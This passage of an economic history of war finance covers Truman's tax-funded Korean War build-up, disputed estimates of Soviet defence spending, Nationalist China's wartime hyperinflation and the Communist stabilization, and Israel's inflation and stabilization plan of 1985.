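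Military spending rose by 9.1 percent of GDP between 1950 and 1953. Higher revenue covered 4.2 points of the increase and lower non-military spending covered 3.9, together nearly nine-tenths of it. By this measure, cuts elsewhere were almost as important as taxes in paying for the Korean War, though writers often credit taxes.

### The tax laws of 1950 and 1951

Congress passed three tax increases in little more than a year. The Revenue Act of 1950 reversed part of the income tax cuts of 1945 and 1948 and raised the top corporate rate from 38 to 45 percent, according to the Tax Policy Center. The Congressional Research Service puts the act's yield at 1.3 percent of GDP. The Excess Profits Tax of 1950 raised the corporate rate again, to 47 percent, and added a tax on unusually high profits. Congress expected it to raise $3.3 billion a year, or about 1 percent of GDP, with about 70,000 companies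 liable for the tax on excess profits, according to a report in the FRASER archive.

In February 1951 Truman asked Congress for more taxes. His message (Truman Library, 1951) estimated that the government would spend $71.6 billion in the coming fiscal year and collect $55.1 billion under existing law. He wanted at least $10 billion in new taxes at once: $4 billion from personal income tax, $3 billion from corporations and $3 billion from taxes on particular goods. The rest of the increase would follow later in the year.

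Truman gave three reasons for funding the military buildup with taxes instead of debt. Avoiding debt would leave the country better prepared for the next emergency. Taxes could also spread the cost fairly, whereas borrowing would pass it on to the next generation. And a deficit would increase spending while factories were switching to weapons, which would worsen inflation and make price controls harder to enforce. He admitted that the rich could not pay for everything, because most of the country's income went to people earning between $2,000 and $10,000 a year.

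The Revenue Act of 1951 raised taxes on incomes, corporate profits, alcohol, tobacco, petrol and cars, but by only about half of what Truman had requested as a first instalment. Most of the increases were due to expire by early 1954. The deficit stayed small partly because the economy boomed and incomes grew quickly. Truman also imposed wage and price controls, without bringing back rationing. From March 1951, the Accord began to free the Federal Reserve from supporting bond prices.

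Hall and Sargent calculate that taxes paid for 36.8 percent of the war's cost, while debt and new money paid for 45.5 percent. Several other economists put the tax share at 100 percent. The estimates differ because Hall and Sargent assume that in peacetime the government would have kept running surpluses before interest and paying down its Second World War debt. They therefore count each dollar of debt that it failed to repay as borrowing for the war.

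That is a fair way to measure the cost, but it depends on what the government would have done without the war. In Congressional Research Service figures, the surplus before interest had already shrunk to about 0.6 percent of GDP in fiscal 1950, before the war could have affected it. Some of the borrowing that Hall and Sargent attribute to Korea might therefore have happened anyway. Either way, the debt ratio fell during the war.

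Truman's policy did not fully protect savers. Hall and Sargent find that holders of federal bonds lost money in real terms as soon as the war began, which had not happened at the start of any earlier American war. Over the 15 years after the war ended, federal bonds returned an average of only 1.1 percent a year after inflation.

### Would the same policy have worked in the 1940s?

In *The Macroeconomic Effects of War Finance in the United States*, Ohanian (1997) used a model of the American economy to swap the financial policies of the Second World War and the Korean War. In one experiment, the government paid for the Second World War almost entirely with higher taxes, as it did for the Korean War. In the other, it borrowed for the Korean War as it had for the Second World War.

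Paying for the Second World War entirely with taxes would have made output and people's welfare much lower than they were, the kind of loss tax smoothing is meant to avoid. The Congressional Research Service reaches a similar conclusion without a model, judging that taxes alone would have had to rise by an impossible amount in the 1940s. By Hall and Sargent's figures, the Korean War cost about 15 percent of a year's GDP, an eighth as much as the Second World War.

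Ohanian's result does not mean Truman's policy was a mistake. The Korean build-up was small enough for taxes to cover, and much of it lasted. Military spending was still 8.9 percent of GDP in 1963, ten years after the armistice and almost four points above its 1950 level. By Barro's rule, Truman probably taxed too much to cover the war's temporary peak in spending, but he was right to raise taxes for the part of the build-up that lasted.

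### What the Soviet Union spent

Nobody knows how much the Soviet Union spent on its armed forces. Its published defence budget stayed between 17 and 18 billion roubles a year in the 1970s and early 1980s, which came to 2.8 percent of gross national product in 1980. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, calls this figure a transparent lie and compares it with other estimates for the same year.

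The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) each made its own estimate. So did the economist Dmitri Steinberg, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and William Lee, a former CIA employee who became a critic of the agency.

| Estimate for 1980 | Billion roubles | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| DIA | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3% |
| Lee | 93–106 | 15.0–17.1% |
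| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| Steinberg | 81 | 13.1% |
| Soviet budget, on the definition adopted in 1989 | 49 | 7.9% |
| SIPRI | 49 | 7.9% |
| Soviet budget as published at the time | 17 | 2.8% |

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Two former Soviet defence officials, Iurii Masliukov and Evgenii Glubokov, later explained that the published budget had left out weapons purchases and military research. Officials had moved both into a general heading for financing the national economy in order to influence arms control talks, since Moscow repeatedly proposed that both sides cut their military budgets. Even the fuller figures of 1989 omitted items such as investment in arms factories. Including these items would have raised that year's total from 8.6 to 10 percent of GNP.

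The methods also differed. The CIA counted tanks, aircraft and soldiers, estimated what each cost, and added up the results. Lee took the output of the Soviet machinery industry, subtracted all the civilian uses he could identify, and treated the remainder as weapons. Lee's method magnifies small errors. If the industry produces 100 and civilian uses are 80, overestimating civilian uses by 5 percent makes the military remainder 16 instead of 20.

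Soviet military spending was also hard to measure because Soviet prices did not reflect what goods were worth. The CIA's *Many Burdens of Defense* put the military burden at 8 percent of GNP in rouble prices and 11 percent in dollar prices. Weapons kept improving, so analysts had to decide how much of any price rise reflected higher quality and how much was hidden inflation. In the 1970s new intelligence put Soviet military spending for 1970 at 50 billion roubles, more than double the CIA's existing figure. The agency revised its estimate upwards but said it would have done so without the new intelligence.

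Estimates of the Soviet defence burden still differed widely after Moscow became more open. *The Embattled Soviet Economy*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that in the spring of 1989 the defence minister still put the burden at 3 percent of GNP, while Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, said 9 percent. American intelligence kept to its estimate of 15–17 percent, and the Committee on the Present Danger, a private American group, said 23–25 percent. Harrison published a Soviet document dated January 1981 with figures higher than any earlier estimate, but its origin is unknown and he could not be sure it was genuine.

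The middle of the range of estimates for Soviet military spending seems most likely. Steinberg asked Soviet statisticians and former arms industry managers about hidden costs in 1990 and 1991, but could not find enough to raise the total for 1989 above 133 billion roubles, about 14 percent of GNP. The United States spent about as large a share in 1953 but soon reduced it. In the early 1980s the CIA put the American share at 7 percent and thought the Soviet share had stayed roughly constant since 1965.

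### Shortages instead of inflation

The Soviet government owned nearly all firms and set most prices, so it could take resources for the military without first taxing households. Harrison explains that the military and investment budgets determined how much was left for consumers. If the military took more steel, trucks or food, households got less, whatever their wages were.

Planners had to keep wages roughly in line with the goods in the shops. Suppose households earn 100 roubles in a year and the shops offer goods worth 90 at official prices. Prices cannot rise, so the shelves empty, queues grow and people are forced to save 10 roubles they would rather have spent. Harrison uses soldiers' pay to show how this forced saving reduces the value of money. If the state paid conscripts more without producing more consumer goods, they would have more roubles, but each rouble would be less likely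 to buy anything.

After five years, the households in this example have built up 50 roubles of unwanted savings. If the government then frees prices and people try to spend those savings along with the year's income, they have 150 roubles to spend on goods worth 90 at the old prices, and prices rise by two-thirds. Freeing prices in the first year would have raised them by only 11 percent. Economists disagreed about how much of actual Soviet saving was forced, because people also saved by choice and could buy food at free prices in farmers' markets.

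The imbalance grew rapidly in the second half of the 1980s. The budget deficit rose from 2 or 3 percent of output in 1985 to 8 or 9 percent by 1988, and the government covered most of it with credit from the state bank. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and a campaign against alcohol reduced one of the state's main sources of tax revenue. Reforms also let firms keep more of their profits and pay higher wages. In 1991 the Soviet republics withheld much of the revenue they owed to the central government.

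The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and Russia freed most prices on 2 January 1992. Consumer prices rose about 3.5-fold that month and about 26-fold over the year. By the end of the year, savings of 100 roubles bought what about 4 roubles had bought at the start. The jump in January came largely from money that people had been unable to spend under fixed prices. But prices rose another seven- to eightfold between February and December, mainly because the central bank kept lending heavily to state firms and to other former Soviet republics that still used the rouble.

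Military spending cannot explain that later inflation. The Russian government cut weapons purchases by about two-thirds in 1992, while prices were rising fastest.

### Did the arms race ruin the Soviet Union?

A popular explanation of the Soviet collapse is that the country bankrupted itself trying to keep up with the United States. Harrison presents this argument as a model based on work by the economist Murray Wolfson. In this model, the Soviet Union needs enough investment to replace worn-out equipment, enough consumption to keep people loyal and working, and enough weapons to deter an American attack. American military spending grows with the American economy, so if the Soviet economy grows more slowly, it eventually cannot produce all three. Then either its industry decays, its people stop cooperating or its defences become inadequate.

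The Soviet economy was smaller than the American one, so matching American forces took a larger share of its output. Soviet leaders also seem to have given little weight to the cost. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* found that defence programmes stayed well funded even when growth slowed.

Harrison nevertheless doubts the argument, partly because countries rarely have such fixed minimum needs. Germany tripled its war production between 1941 and 1944, under heavy bombing, while its civilians got by with less. Studies across market economies have also found no consistent link between peacetime military spending and growth. Military spending makes people poorer if it comes out of consumption, but it need not slow growth, and even if it comes out of investment, it should slow growth only for a time. The planned Soviet economy may have been less adaptable. If it had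 particular trouble replacing workers with machines, it needed ever more investment to keep growing, and devoting a constant share of output to the military would have become harder to bear.

The timing fits the theory poorly too. In the late 1980s Gorbachev lowered his government's view of how much defence it needed, to leave more for investment and consumption, but the economy began to collapse in 1990. However, Masliukov and Glubokov date the peak of real military spending to 1988–89, so savings from the cuts had little time to reach consumers, which weakens this objection a little.

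The arms race probably made the Soviet Union poorer and less able to absorb the loss of oil revenue. The race seems to have contributed less to the final breakdown than growing deficits, rising wages and the republics' refusal to pay. Those failures spread quickly because the government had loosened its control over firms but still fixed their prices.

### Taxes, secrecy and price controls

A lack of taxing power explains German borrowing in 1914 better than it explains the Mefo bills. By 1933 the Reich had the national income tax and the tax offices that Erzberger had created. The slump had reduced their revenue, and the government could not ask taxpayers to fund weapons it denied buying. Secrecy therefore best explains how the bills began, but not why the Reich kept spending more than it raised in taxes after April 1938, when it had stopped hiding the build-up. By then price controls were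 hiding the effects on the currency, and there was no independent parliament to object.

Truman needed Congress to approve both the spending and the taxes, and he had a mass income tax that employers already withheld from wages. He used the price rises of 1946–48 to argue for higher taxes. The German government had more reason to fear inflation because of the hyperinflation of 1923, but it froze prices and then dismissed the bankers who warned that this would not be enough.

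In the 1980s, the United States built up its military without at first raising taxes or controlling prices. Military spending rose from 4.9 percent of GDP in 1980 to 6.2 percent in 1986. President Reagan cut taxes in 1981, and the deficit reached 6 percent of GDP in 1983, the largest since the Second World War. Inflation nevertheless fell from 9.7 to 2.4 percent between 1981 and 1986, because the Federal Reserve kept money tight and foreigners lent heavily. The build-up led to high interest rates instead, and in 1983 companies with medium-grade credit paid about 10 percentage points above inflation to borrow. Congress reversed some of the tax cuts in 1982, raised payroll taxes in 1983 and passed another deficit reduction law in 1984, but the budget did not balance until 1998.

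## China's wartime inflation, 1937–1949

When Japan invaded in July 1937, China's Nationalist government had no mass income tax and could not enforce price controls across the country, so it could not pay for a war the way the United States later did. Under Chiang Kai-shek, it fought Japan until 1945 and then the Communists, paying for both wars mainly by printing money. By the time the Communists took Shanghai in May 1949, the Nationalists' currency was practically worthless.

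### Taxes lost to occupation

Before the war, most revenue came from customs duties, a salt tax and taxes on other goods, which officials collected at ports, salt works and factories. Japan took the main ports and industrial cities within sixteen months of the war's start. The government had begun an income tax only in 1936, and its land records dated from imperial times. It also had poor credit because it had forced lenders to accept "reorganizations" of its debt in 1932 and 1936, as Tooze recounts in *Chartbook Newsletter #26*.

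The government retreated inland and relied on advances from its own banks, which issued the notes it spent. According to a Cato Institute history, the government had promised the central bank independence but never granted it. Deficits equaled about three-quarters of wartime spending. Savers bought less than 5 percent of the bonds on offer and foreign credits were modest, so new money covered nearly all of the deficits. The note issue roughly tripled between July 1937 and June 1940, according to official figures reported by Matsuoka. *Origins of the Chinese Hyperinflation* (Habegger, 1988) reports that the presses eventually fell so far behind that the government had notes printed in England and flown over the Himalayas.

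Prices rose slowly at first because many people expected the currency to recover and saved their notes, and because the interior had plenty of food. Then the 1940 harvest failed, just as Chiang was expanding the army from 2.5 million men to 4.5 million. Inflation was 68 percent in 1939 and about twice that in 1941, and prices tripled in 1942.

Tooze takes most of this from *The Inflationary Spiral* (1958) by Chang Kia-ngau, a banker who became governor of the Central Bank of China in 1947. Tooze also consulted Campbell and Tullock's *Hyperinflation in China, 1937-49* (1954). In Tooze's reading, money printing and the shortage of goods combined to raise prices. For example, new recruits left the fields and spent their pay around the army camps, which drove up local prices and wages.

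### Grain and gold

Inflation taxes only people who hold money, and most Chinese held little. Time's wartime report *CHINA* estimated that 160 million peasants in unoccupied China lived by barter, and that inflation affected only the remaining quarter of the population.

In 1941 the central government took over the land tax from the provinces and began collecting it in grain. This reached the peasants whom inflation had missed. Grain also kept its value between assessment and payment, and the government could feed soldiers and officials with it directly instead of printing money to buy rice. Between 1942 and 1944 the government also forced landholders to lend it part of their harvest. But officials relied on land records that were decades out of date, so they could not share the burden fairly, and peasants deeply resented the levies. The government kept collecting them in 1946 and 1947, while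 also conscripting peasants' sons.

Selling gold and dollars was a gentler way to reduce the amount of money in circulation, as long as the government did not spend the banknotes it received. During the war, the finance minister, H. H. Kung, undid much of this effect by spending banknotes to buy gold back. He told an American Treasury official that sales had been small and that the government bought back much of the gold to keep its price up, as Gauss (1943) reported in *The Ambassador in China (Gauss) to the Secretary of State*. The government sold gold again after the war but stopped early in 1947, and the premier, T. V. Soong, resigned in March. Foreign reserves fell from $850 million in December 1945 to at most $190 million in November 1948.

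### A missed chance in 1947

Victory over Japan briefly lowered prices, and the government dropped most of its wartime controls. But fighting with the Communists resumed in 1946, so the government could not cut the army. *Chinese Hyperinflation* (Encyclopedia of Money, 2010) puts revenue at 37 percent of spending that year.

A price freeze in February 1947 led merchants to hoard goods or sell them on the black market. In May the Central Bank proposed cutting the monthly deficit from 1.5 trillion yuan to 1 trillion and covering the rest with savings deposits and bonds. The Finance Ministry replied that prices had to stabilize before it could cut the deficit. Chiang hesitated and the plan lapsed. The bank had offered $100 million of bonds payable in dollars, but the public bought no more than $25 million, and the government later defaulted on the dollar payments.

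That summer the government began selling cheap imported food and cotton to the 11 million people in five large cities. Farmers and merchants could not compete with its prices, so they sent less to the coast, and prices rose further elsewhere. By June 1948 wholesale prices in Shanghai were rising by 260 percent a month.

### The gold yuan

On 19 August 1948 the government replaced the old currency with the gold yuan, at 3 million to one. It fixed the gold yuan at four to the US dollar and froze prices at that day's level. It also banned private holdings of gold, silver and foreign money, which people had to exchange for gold yuan by 30 September. According to a press report in Papers Past, Chinese citizens also had to register any property abroad worth more than $3,000.

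The finance minister, Wang Yun-wu, explained the plan to American officials in Washington that September. Lovett (1948) recorded the figures in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*. The government had promised to issue no more than 2 billion gold yuan, and Wang said it needed 200 million to redeem the old notes. (Tooze gives 200 million as the limit.) Even if the government had kept its promise, it could have multiplied the money supply tenfold. Germany's limit in 1923 had been much tighter. Wang expected a deficit of 1.1 billion gold yuan over a year and reassured the Americans that this was "well within the limit".

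Wang's figures also show that the government could gain little more from printing money. At four to the dollar, the old notes were worth about $50 million in total, while the government was spending more than $1 billion a year. With so little real money left to tax, it could cover a large deficit only through enormous inflation, unless people came to trust the new notes and hold more of them.

The forced exchange added to the money supply, because the government paid some 680 million new gold yuan for the roughly $170 million of gold, silver and foreign currency that people surrendered. A similar exchange had done no harm in Austria in 1923, but Austrians had chosen to hold crowns, whereas the Chinese had no choice and their government was still printing money to pay for a war. Wang admitted that most of the surrendered assets had come from the middle classes and that the "well-to-do" had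 yet to comply.

The American ambassador's report of 30 September, *The Ambassador in China (Stuart) to the Secretary of State* (Stuart, 1948), was much gloomier. Stuart put the first month's deficit at 200 to 250 million gold yuan, at least as much as the entire stock of old money had been worth. The government covered almost all of it with new notes, and more than 925 million were already in circulation. The head of the tax administration did not plan to raise direct or commodity taxes, because he thought higher rates would only increase evasion.

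### Seventy days in Shanghai

Chiang sent his son, Chiang Ching-kuo, to enforce the price freeze in Shanghai. Coble (2023), in *1948*, calls what followed a reign of terror. The secret police searched for hoarded goods and foreign money, and Chiang Ching-kuo turned leading bankers and industrialists against the government. He also went after David Kung, a favourite nephew of Madame Chiang, which caused a crisis in the ruling family. In Chang's account, fear kept prices and money in balance in Shanghai for about six weeks.

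*Hyper Inflated* (Conrad, 2020) explains that the police could control Shanghai but not the provinces that supplied it. By late September, prices had roughly doubled in most western and northern cities. A merchant who bought rice at those prices would lose money selling it in Shanghai at August prices, so goods stopped arriving, but banknotes kept flowing in from the rest of the country. The Spectator (1949) reported that landowners and merchants in the countryside held on to their silver dollars and rice.

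In October shoppers bought whatever they could find, and traders refused to sell at the fixed prices. The government lifted the controls at the start of November. The American consul general, Cabot (1948), reported in *The Consul General at Shanghai (Cabot) to the Secretary of State* that this had broken Chiang Ching-kuo's hold on the city after 70 days. The government also removed the limit on issuing notes that month and offered to sell gold again. Crowds mobbed the Shanghai banks in December, and people died in the crush. The government suspended the gold sales on 24 December, and Stuart reported by telegram that prices in Nanking and Shanghai had risen by about half in a week.

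The price of a US dollar is a better record of the currency's decline than the published price indexes, which disagree with each other. The table combines figures from the Nassau Institute's *China's Great Inflation Helped Bring Communists to Power*, *Time* magazine and American diplomats. It converts gold yuan into old yuan at the official rate of 3 million old yuan to one gold yuan.

| Date | Old yuan per US dollar |
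|---|---|
| June 1937 | 3.41 |
| December 1941 (black market) | 18.93 |
| End of 1945 | 1,222 |
| August 1948 (official rate) | 12 million |
| November 1948 | 120 million |
| Mid-April 1949 | 390 billion |
| May 1949 | 70 trillion |

### What inflation did to the state

Inflation did the most harm to people on government salaries, including officials, soldiers, and teachers in state schools. Wang told the Americans that the government had cut civil servants' pay to a third of its pre-war level in order to absorb part of the rise in military spending. He said soldiers' pay had not changed, which is hard to reconcile with *Time*'s wartime report that inflation hurt soldiers, among others.

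The government tried to make up for low salaries with special rice rations. It also increased the central departments' staff from 8,000 in 1936 to 200,000 in March 1945. Tooze interprets this growth as a sign of desperation, since a government job was better than none even when nobody could live on the pay. The result was a large administration whose staff needed a second income. Many of them controlled grain, licences or conscription lists, and corruption was common. The Nationalists had a reputation for corruption before prices took off, so inflation was not the only cause, but the fall in real pay made it much harder for officials to stay honest.

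The government then lost much of its support in the cities because of the gold yuan. Middle-class families who had obeyed the law and exchanged their gold for notes in September held notes worth a tenth as much by mid-November, while those who had hidden their gold still had it. Alexander judges in *The Reds Create a People's Republic* that the reform destroyed practically all remaining faith in the government.

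By April 1949 so many people were refusing the gold yuan that the government and the army had trouble buying goods and services. The finance minister, S. Y. Liu, told Stuart that the government could last only two more weeks without new credit. He asked the Americans to freeze Chinese citizens' assets in the United States or reveal who owned them. His colleagues were also trying to persuade Chiang Kai-shek, who had stepped down as president in January, to release the foreign assets he still controlled.

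### Did inflation lose the war?

Tooze writes that widespread anger over hyperinflation brought the Communists to power. The Nassau Institute thinks it would be an exaggeration to call inflation the only cause, and points to the Nationalists' dictatorial rule, corruption and brutality. The order of events supports caution about inflation's role. The government survived a near-total loss in the currency's value between 1937 and 1945. Stuart's report that the army could no longer buy what it needed is the most direct evidence that inflation hurt the war effort, but it dates from April 1949, after the Nationalists had lost Manchuria and their best armies north of the Yangtze.

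Defeat also damaged the currency. The gold yuan lost about half its black-market value in one week in early October 1948, and British officials in Hong Kong attributed the loss of confidence to defeats in Manchuria and North China. The army had problems besides money. When the United States voted aid in 1948, American experts doubted that the Nationalists could get the extra supplies to the front.

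Printing money to fight a civil war did not have to ruin the currency completely. The Communists did it too, with far less inflation than the Nationalists. Huang (2013), in *Constructing a National Oikonomia*, finds that in Communist-held Manchuria the military took more than 80 percent of the budget, and that 49 percent of the notes issued in 1948 went to cover government spending. Prices there rose about 20-fold between 1947 and 1949, while prices in the Nationalist currencies rose a few hundred million-fold.

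The Communists put another 28 percent of their new notes into stocks of goods, which state traders could sell when prices rose. They had developed the method in Shandong province, where they spent about half the new notes on grain, cotton, cloth and peanuts. Military success also helped, because it brought more people into the area where the notes were used. In 1944 the supply of Shandong's Communist currency grew by 100 to 200 percent, but the population using it grew by 200 to 300 percent.

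Inflation probably weakened the Nationalists most by gradually wearing down the officials and soldiers they depended on over many years. That would have made defeats more likely and harder to recover from. Nobody can say how the war would have gone with a sound currency, because a government able to tax well enough to maintain one would have been stronger in other ways too.

### How the Communists stopped it

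Inflation continued under the Communists. They had introduced their own currency, the renminbi, in December 1948. Within two weeks of their taking Shanghai in May 1949, it lost 91 percent of its value against silver coins, and prices rose by 170 percent. On 10 June about 1,000 soldiers and 200 plainclothes police raided the Shanghai exchange and arrested 238 people. Speculators then moved from silver to grain, coal and cotton. In July basic prices in Peiping, now Beijing, were still almost doubling every two weeks, according to an eyewitness letter to the Institute of Current World Affairs (1949). The writer blamed shortages and continued printing of money, and reported that grain requisitions for an army of three to four million had left some farmers short of food.

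To encourage people to keep money in the bank, the new government offered deposits measured in a unit based on the combined price of rice, cotton yarn, vegetable oil and coal. If that price doubled, the depositor got back twice as many renminbi. These deposits in Shanghai's state banks increased 15-fold between June and December. Employers had to tie wages to the price of rice, which was riskier. Cabot reported on 2 July that rice had doubled in price since mid-June and that foreign firms could no longer cover their payrolls from sales.

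Prices jumped again in November. This time Chen Yun, who ran economic policy, sent almost a million tons of grain and more than two million bolts of cloth to the big cities in less than two weeks. Most of the grain came by rail from Manchuria. State shops sold these goods for renminbi, which lowered prices and took money out of circulation. Price rises slowed in December and stopped in March 1950.

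That month the government also took central control of taxes, spending and state trade, and ordered every public body to keep its spare cash in the People's Bank. Burdekin and Wang (1999), in *A Novel End to the Big Inflation in China in 1950*, emphasize that inflation ended before the deficit had fallen much. They partly credit the state trading companies, while later fiscal and monetary tightening kept inflation from returning. China's stabilization differs somewhat from those of the 1920s, in which budget reform was central. But Austrian prices had also stopped rising before the budget balanced, and the March decree may likewise have convinced people that the deficit would shrink.

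Stopping the inflation hurt private businesses. State banks gave 80 to 90 percent of their loans to the state sector, and 6,000 businesses closed in Shanghai within two months of April 1950. The government rescued many private firms by giving them contracts, which made them dependent on the state.

The Nationalists and the Communists both used armed police in Shanghai and announced controls on money. But the Communists could also collect grain in distant villages, move it across the country and sell it through their own shops, while Chiang Ching-kuo's authority barely extended beyond the city. The Communists had also nearly won the war and were gaining rich southern provinces to tax, advantages that had little to do with good administration.

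Their administrative reach was also limited. When China entered the Korean War in October 1950, prices jumped again, and state companies could not buy enough cloth at official prices. In January 1951 the government made itself the only legal buyer of the factories' cotton yarn and cloth, the first of several such monopolies. The official consumer price index rose only 44 percent between 1950 and 1978, but the state set many of the prices in it, so, like the Soviet index, it would not have reflected shortages.

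## Israel's defence burden and inflation, 1973–1985

Israel in the 1970s was a democracy with a working income tax, unlike Nationalist China, but its leaders also believed they were fighting for survival. After Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, starting the Yom Kippur War, inflation rose to between 30 and 40 percent a year. By 1984 it had reached 445 percent, according to Country Studies' *Israel The Economy*. Monthly inflation stayed well below the 50 percent that Cagan used to define hyperinflation, and the state did not collapse.

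### Defence, welfare and debt

The Jerusalem Center for Foreign Affairs puts defence spending at less than 10 percent of GDP in the 1950s and 35 percent after the 1973 war. But large budget deficits began before that war. *Israel's Crisis and Economic Reform* (Bruno, 1989) shows that the public sector was close to balance in the early 1960s and then ran an average deficit of 12.6 percent of national product (GNP) from 1967 to 1972. Michael Bruno knew the subject well but had a stake in the conclusions, because he helped design the plan that ended the inflation and then became governor of the Bank of Israel, the central bank.

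Israel's economy boomed after the Six-Day War of 1967, and governments increased spending on the army, social welfare and investment all at once. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, objected that the country could not wave every flag at the same time. When growth collapsed after 1973, governments kept spending. Between 1973 and 1984 public spending averaged 76 percent of GNP, taxes 48 percent and the deficit 17.3 percent. Transfers from abroad, mostly American aid and donations, must have covered the remaining 11 percent or so. Even if all of that had gone to the armed forces, it would have paid for less than a third of a defence bill of 35 percent of GDP. American loans for weapons also added to Israel's foreign debt.

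Israel's foreign debt rose from 20 percent of GNP before 1967 to between 40 and 50 percent just before the 1973 war, and then doubled over the next decade. Domestic debt rose from 50 percent of GNP in 1970 to almost 140 percent. By 1985 total debt was more than 200 percent of GNP.

### Indexation

Between 1980 and 1984 the government raised surprisingly little by creating central-bank money, only 2 or 3 percent of GDP a year, while its deficit ranged from 9 to 15 percent of GDP (Bruno 1986, *Generating a Sharp Disinflation*). It covered the rest by borrowing and selling foreign currency.

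Inflation also cost the government money because it had lent to firms for investment without linking the repayments to prices. Between 1978 and 1982, the loss on these loans came to another 5 to 8 percent of GDP a year. The government could not offset this loss through inflation's effect on its own domestic debt, because its domestic bonds were linked to prices.

Indexation, the automatic adjustment of payments to prices, was widespread in Israel. Wage agreements between employers and the Histadrut, the trade union federation, compensated workers for most of any rise in the cost of living. The delay before compensation shrank from a year to six months, then three, then one. From June 1975 the government devalued the currency in small steps to keep exports competitive. In October 1977 a new government let people open bank accounts linked to the dollar, called Patam, which they could use almost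 like cash. By 1984 the money supply had fallen to 2.2 percent of GNP, while Israelis held liquid assets worth 39 percent of GNP, according to the Bank of Israel's *Annual Report 1985*.

Under this system, a single jump in prices could cause further inflation for a long time. Suppose a devaluation raises prices by 10 percent, and wages and imports each make up half of firms' costs. If wages then rise by 8 percent and the price of foreign currency by 10 percent, costs go up by another 9 percent. The resulting inflation is 9 percent a year if these adjustments come annually, but 9 percent in a single month if they come monthly.

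Government deficits increased imports, and whenever foreign currency ran short, the government devalued the currency and cut subsidies on basic goods, which raised prices directly. The central bank did little to stop these price rises from leading to further inflation. It controlled interest rates but not the amount of credit, and dollar-linked accounts grew in shekel terms every time the shekel fell. Inflation therefore rose in steps, with jumps in 1973–74, 1977, 1979 and 1983–84.

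Leiderman and Razin (1986), in *Propagation of Shocks in a High-Inflation Economy*, tested this account on monthly data for 1980 to 1985. They estimated how the trade deficit, the exchange rate, controlled prices, money creation and consumer prices affected one another, and traced what followed an unexpected change in each. An unexpected increase in the trade deficit did lead to devaluation, money creation and inflation, but the effect peaked within two months and faded. Such changes in the deficit accounted for only 11 percent of the unpredictable variation in inflation.

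Their method assumes that the economy responded in the same way throughout the period, though it includes the jump of 1983 and the freeze of 1985. They had too few observations to check this. But if the effect of each shock did fade, indexation alone could not have kept inflation at 15 percent a month. Something must have kept producing new shocks, and the deficit is the obvious candidate.

### One deficit, two inflation rates

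*Seigniorage, Operating Rules and the High Inflation Trap* (Bruno and Fischer, 1987) offers a different explanation. Because revenue on Cagan's curve has a peak, a government can raise any amount below the maximum at two different inflation rates. In the invented economy used earlier, inflation of about 8 percent a month and inflation of 40 percent a month both bring in 5.4 percent of GDP, so a country at the higher rate endures more inflation without raising more revenue.

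The economy settles at the lower or higher inflation rate depending on how fast people revise their expectations. Between the two rates, money creation raises more than the government needs, so it can print money more slowly than people expect. If people revise their expectations slowly, inflation is lower than they expected and gradually falls to the lower rate. If they revise them very quickly, a small rise in expected inflation leads them to shed so much money that inflation rises anyway, and the economy moves to the higher rate.

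Bruno (1988), in *Econometrics and the Design of Economic Reform*, applied the model to Israel. He estimated that wages recovered 40 percent of a price rise within the same quarter before 1973, and 79 percent after 1979. He put the model's two inflation rates at about 50 and 700 percent a year, and calculated that once inflation passed 5 or 6 percent a month, these fast adjustments would carry it towards the higher one. In this interpretation, Israel's inflation was still rising towards that rate when it reached 400 percent.

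The table compares two periods in which the government relied on money creation to about the same extent. "New money" here means the part of the deficit beyond what economic growth allowed the public to absorb. The third row is the product of the first two.

| | 1968–73 | 1984 to mid-1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Central-bank money in public hands (% of GNP) | 13.4 | 2.1 |
| New money (% of the existing stock, per year) | 18 | 119 |
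| New money (% of GNP) | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Actual inflation (% per year) | 11 | 385 |

If Israel was past the peak of the curve, where a government that needs less revenue ends up with higher inflation, cutting the deficit alone could have made inflation worse. Freezing prices alone would have failed because the deficit and the indexation rules would soon have pushed them up again. Bruno concluded that stopping the inflation required both a budget cut and a freeze.

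The model requires revenue to peak at some rate of inflation, and Benati found no sign of such a peak in 20 hyperinflations. If revenue keeps rising with inflation, each deficit corresponds to only one inflation rate. A simpler explanation for the table is that Israelis held fewer shekels because the Patam accounts gave them a better alternative. Bruno accepts that this happened but thinks the effect was too small to explain the whole change, and he describes his estimates as a rough guide. His advice is easier to defend than his model, because in the first half of 1985 the deficit fell from 16.4 to 10.4 percent of GNP while prices kept rising by about 14 percent a month.

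### The road to July 1985

In 1982 and 1983 the finance minister, Yoram Aridor, tried to lower inflation by devaluing the shekel more slowly, without cutting the budget. Imports became cheap, the trade deficit grew and people began to expect a large devaluation. It came in October 1983, together with a collapse in bank shares. The government guaranteed these shares at well above their real value, which added to its debt. Inflation jumped to 15 percent a month.

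At that rate of inflation, the tax system began to fail. Banks stopped paying income tax because their profits had turned negative, and other taxpayers gained by paying late, as Bruno and Piterman (1987) explain in *Israel's Stabilization*. Revenue fell from 39 to 36 percent of GDP in the 1984 fiscal year. Savers wondered whether the government could meet its obligations and moved their money into dollars.

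After an indecisive election in 1984, the two largest parties, Labour and Likud, formed a government of national unity. From November it negotiated a series of "package deals", in which unions and employers agreed to hold down wages and prices. The first slowed inflation sharply for three months. But the government did not cut its budget and kept devaluing the shekel, which raised import prices until the deal broke down.

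### The plan

In June 1985 the prime minister, Shimon Peres, and the finance minister, Yitzhak Moda'i, gave a small team of officials and professors three weeks to prepare a more drastic plan. Bruno, a member of the team, had learned from the hyperinflations of the 1920s, particularly Germany's, and from Sargent's study of how they ended. MERIP's *Israel's Economic Crisis* (1985) reports that the American economist Herbert Stein drafted ten points that included most of the eventual measures. But an Israeli team had already given the prime minister a similar outline in July 1984.

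The cabinet adopted the plan on 1 July. Its first part was a $1.5 billion cut in the deficit, about 7.5 percent of GDP. The team had wanted $2 billion to $2.5 billion, but ministers ruled out large cuts in defence. Only a fifth of the reduction came from scaling back the government's own activities, and the rest from lower subsidies and higher taxes. The government also decided to cut about 10,000 public jobs, mainly to show that it was serious.

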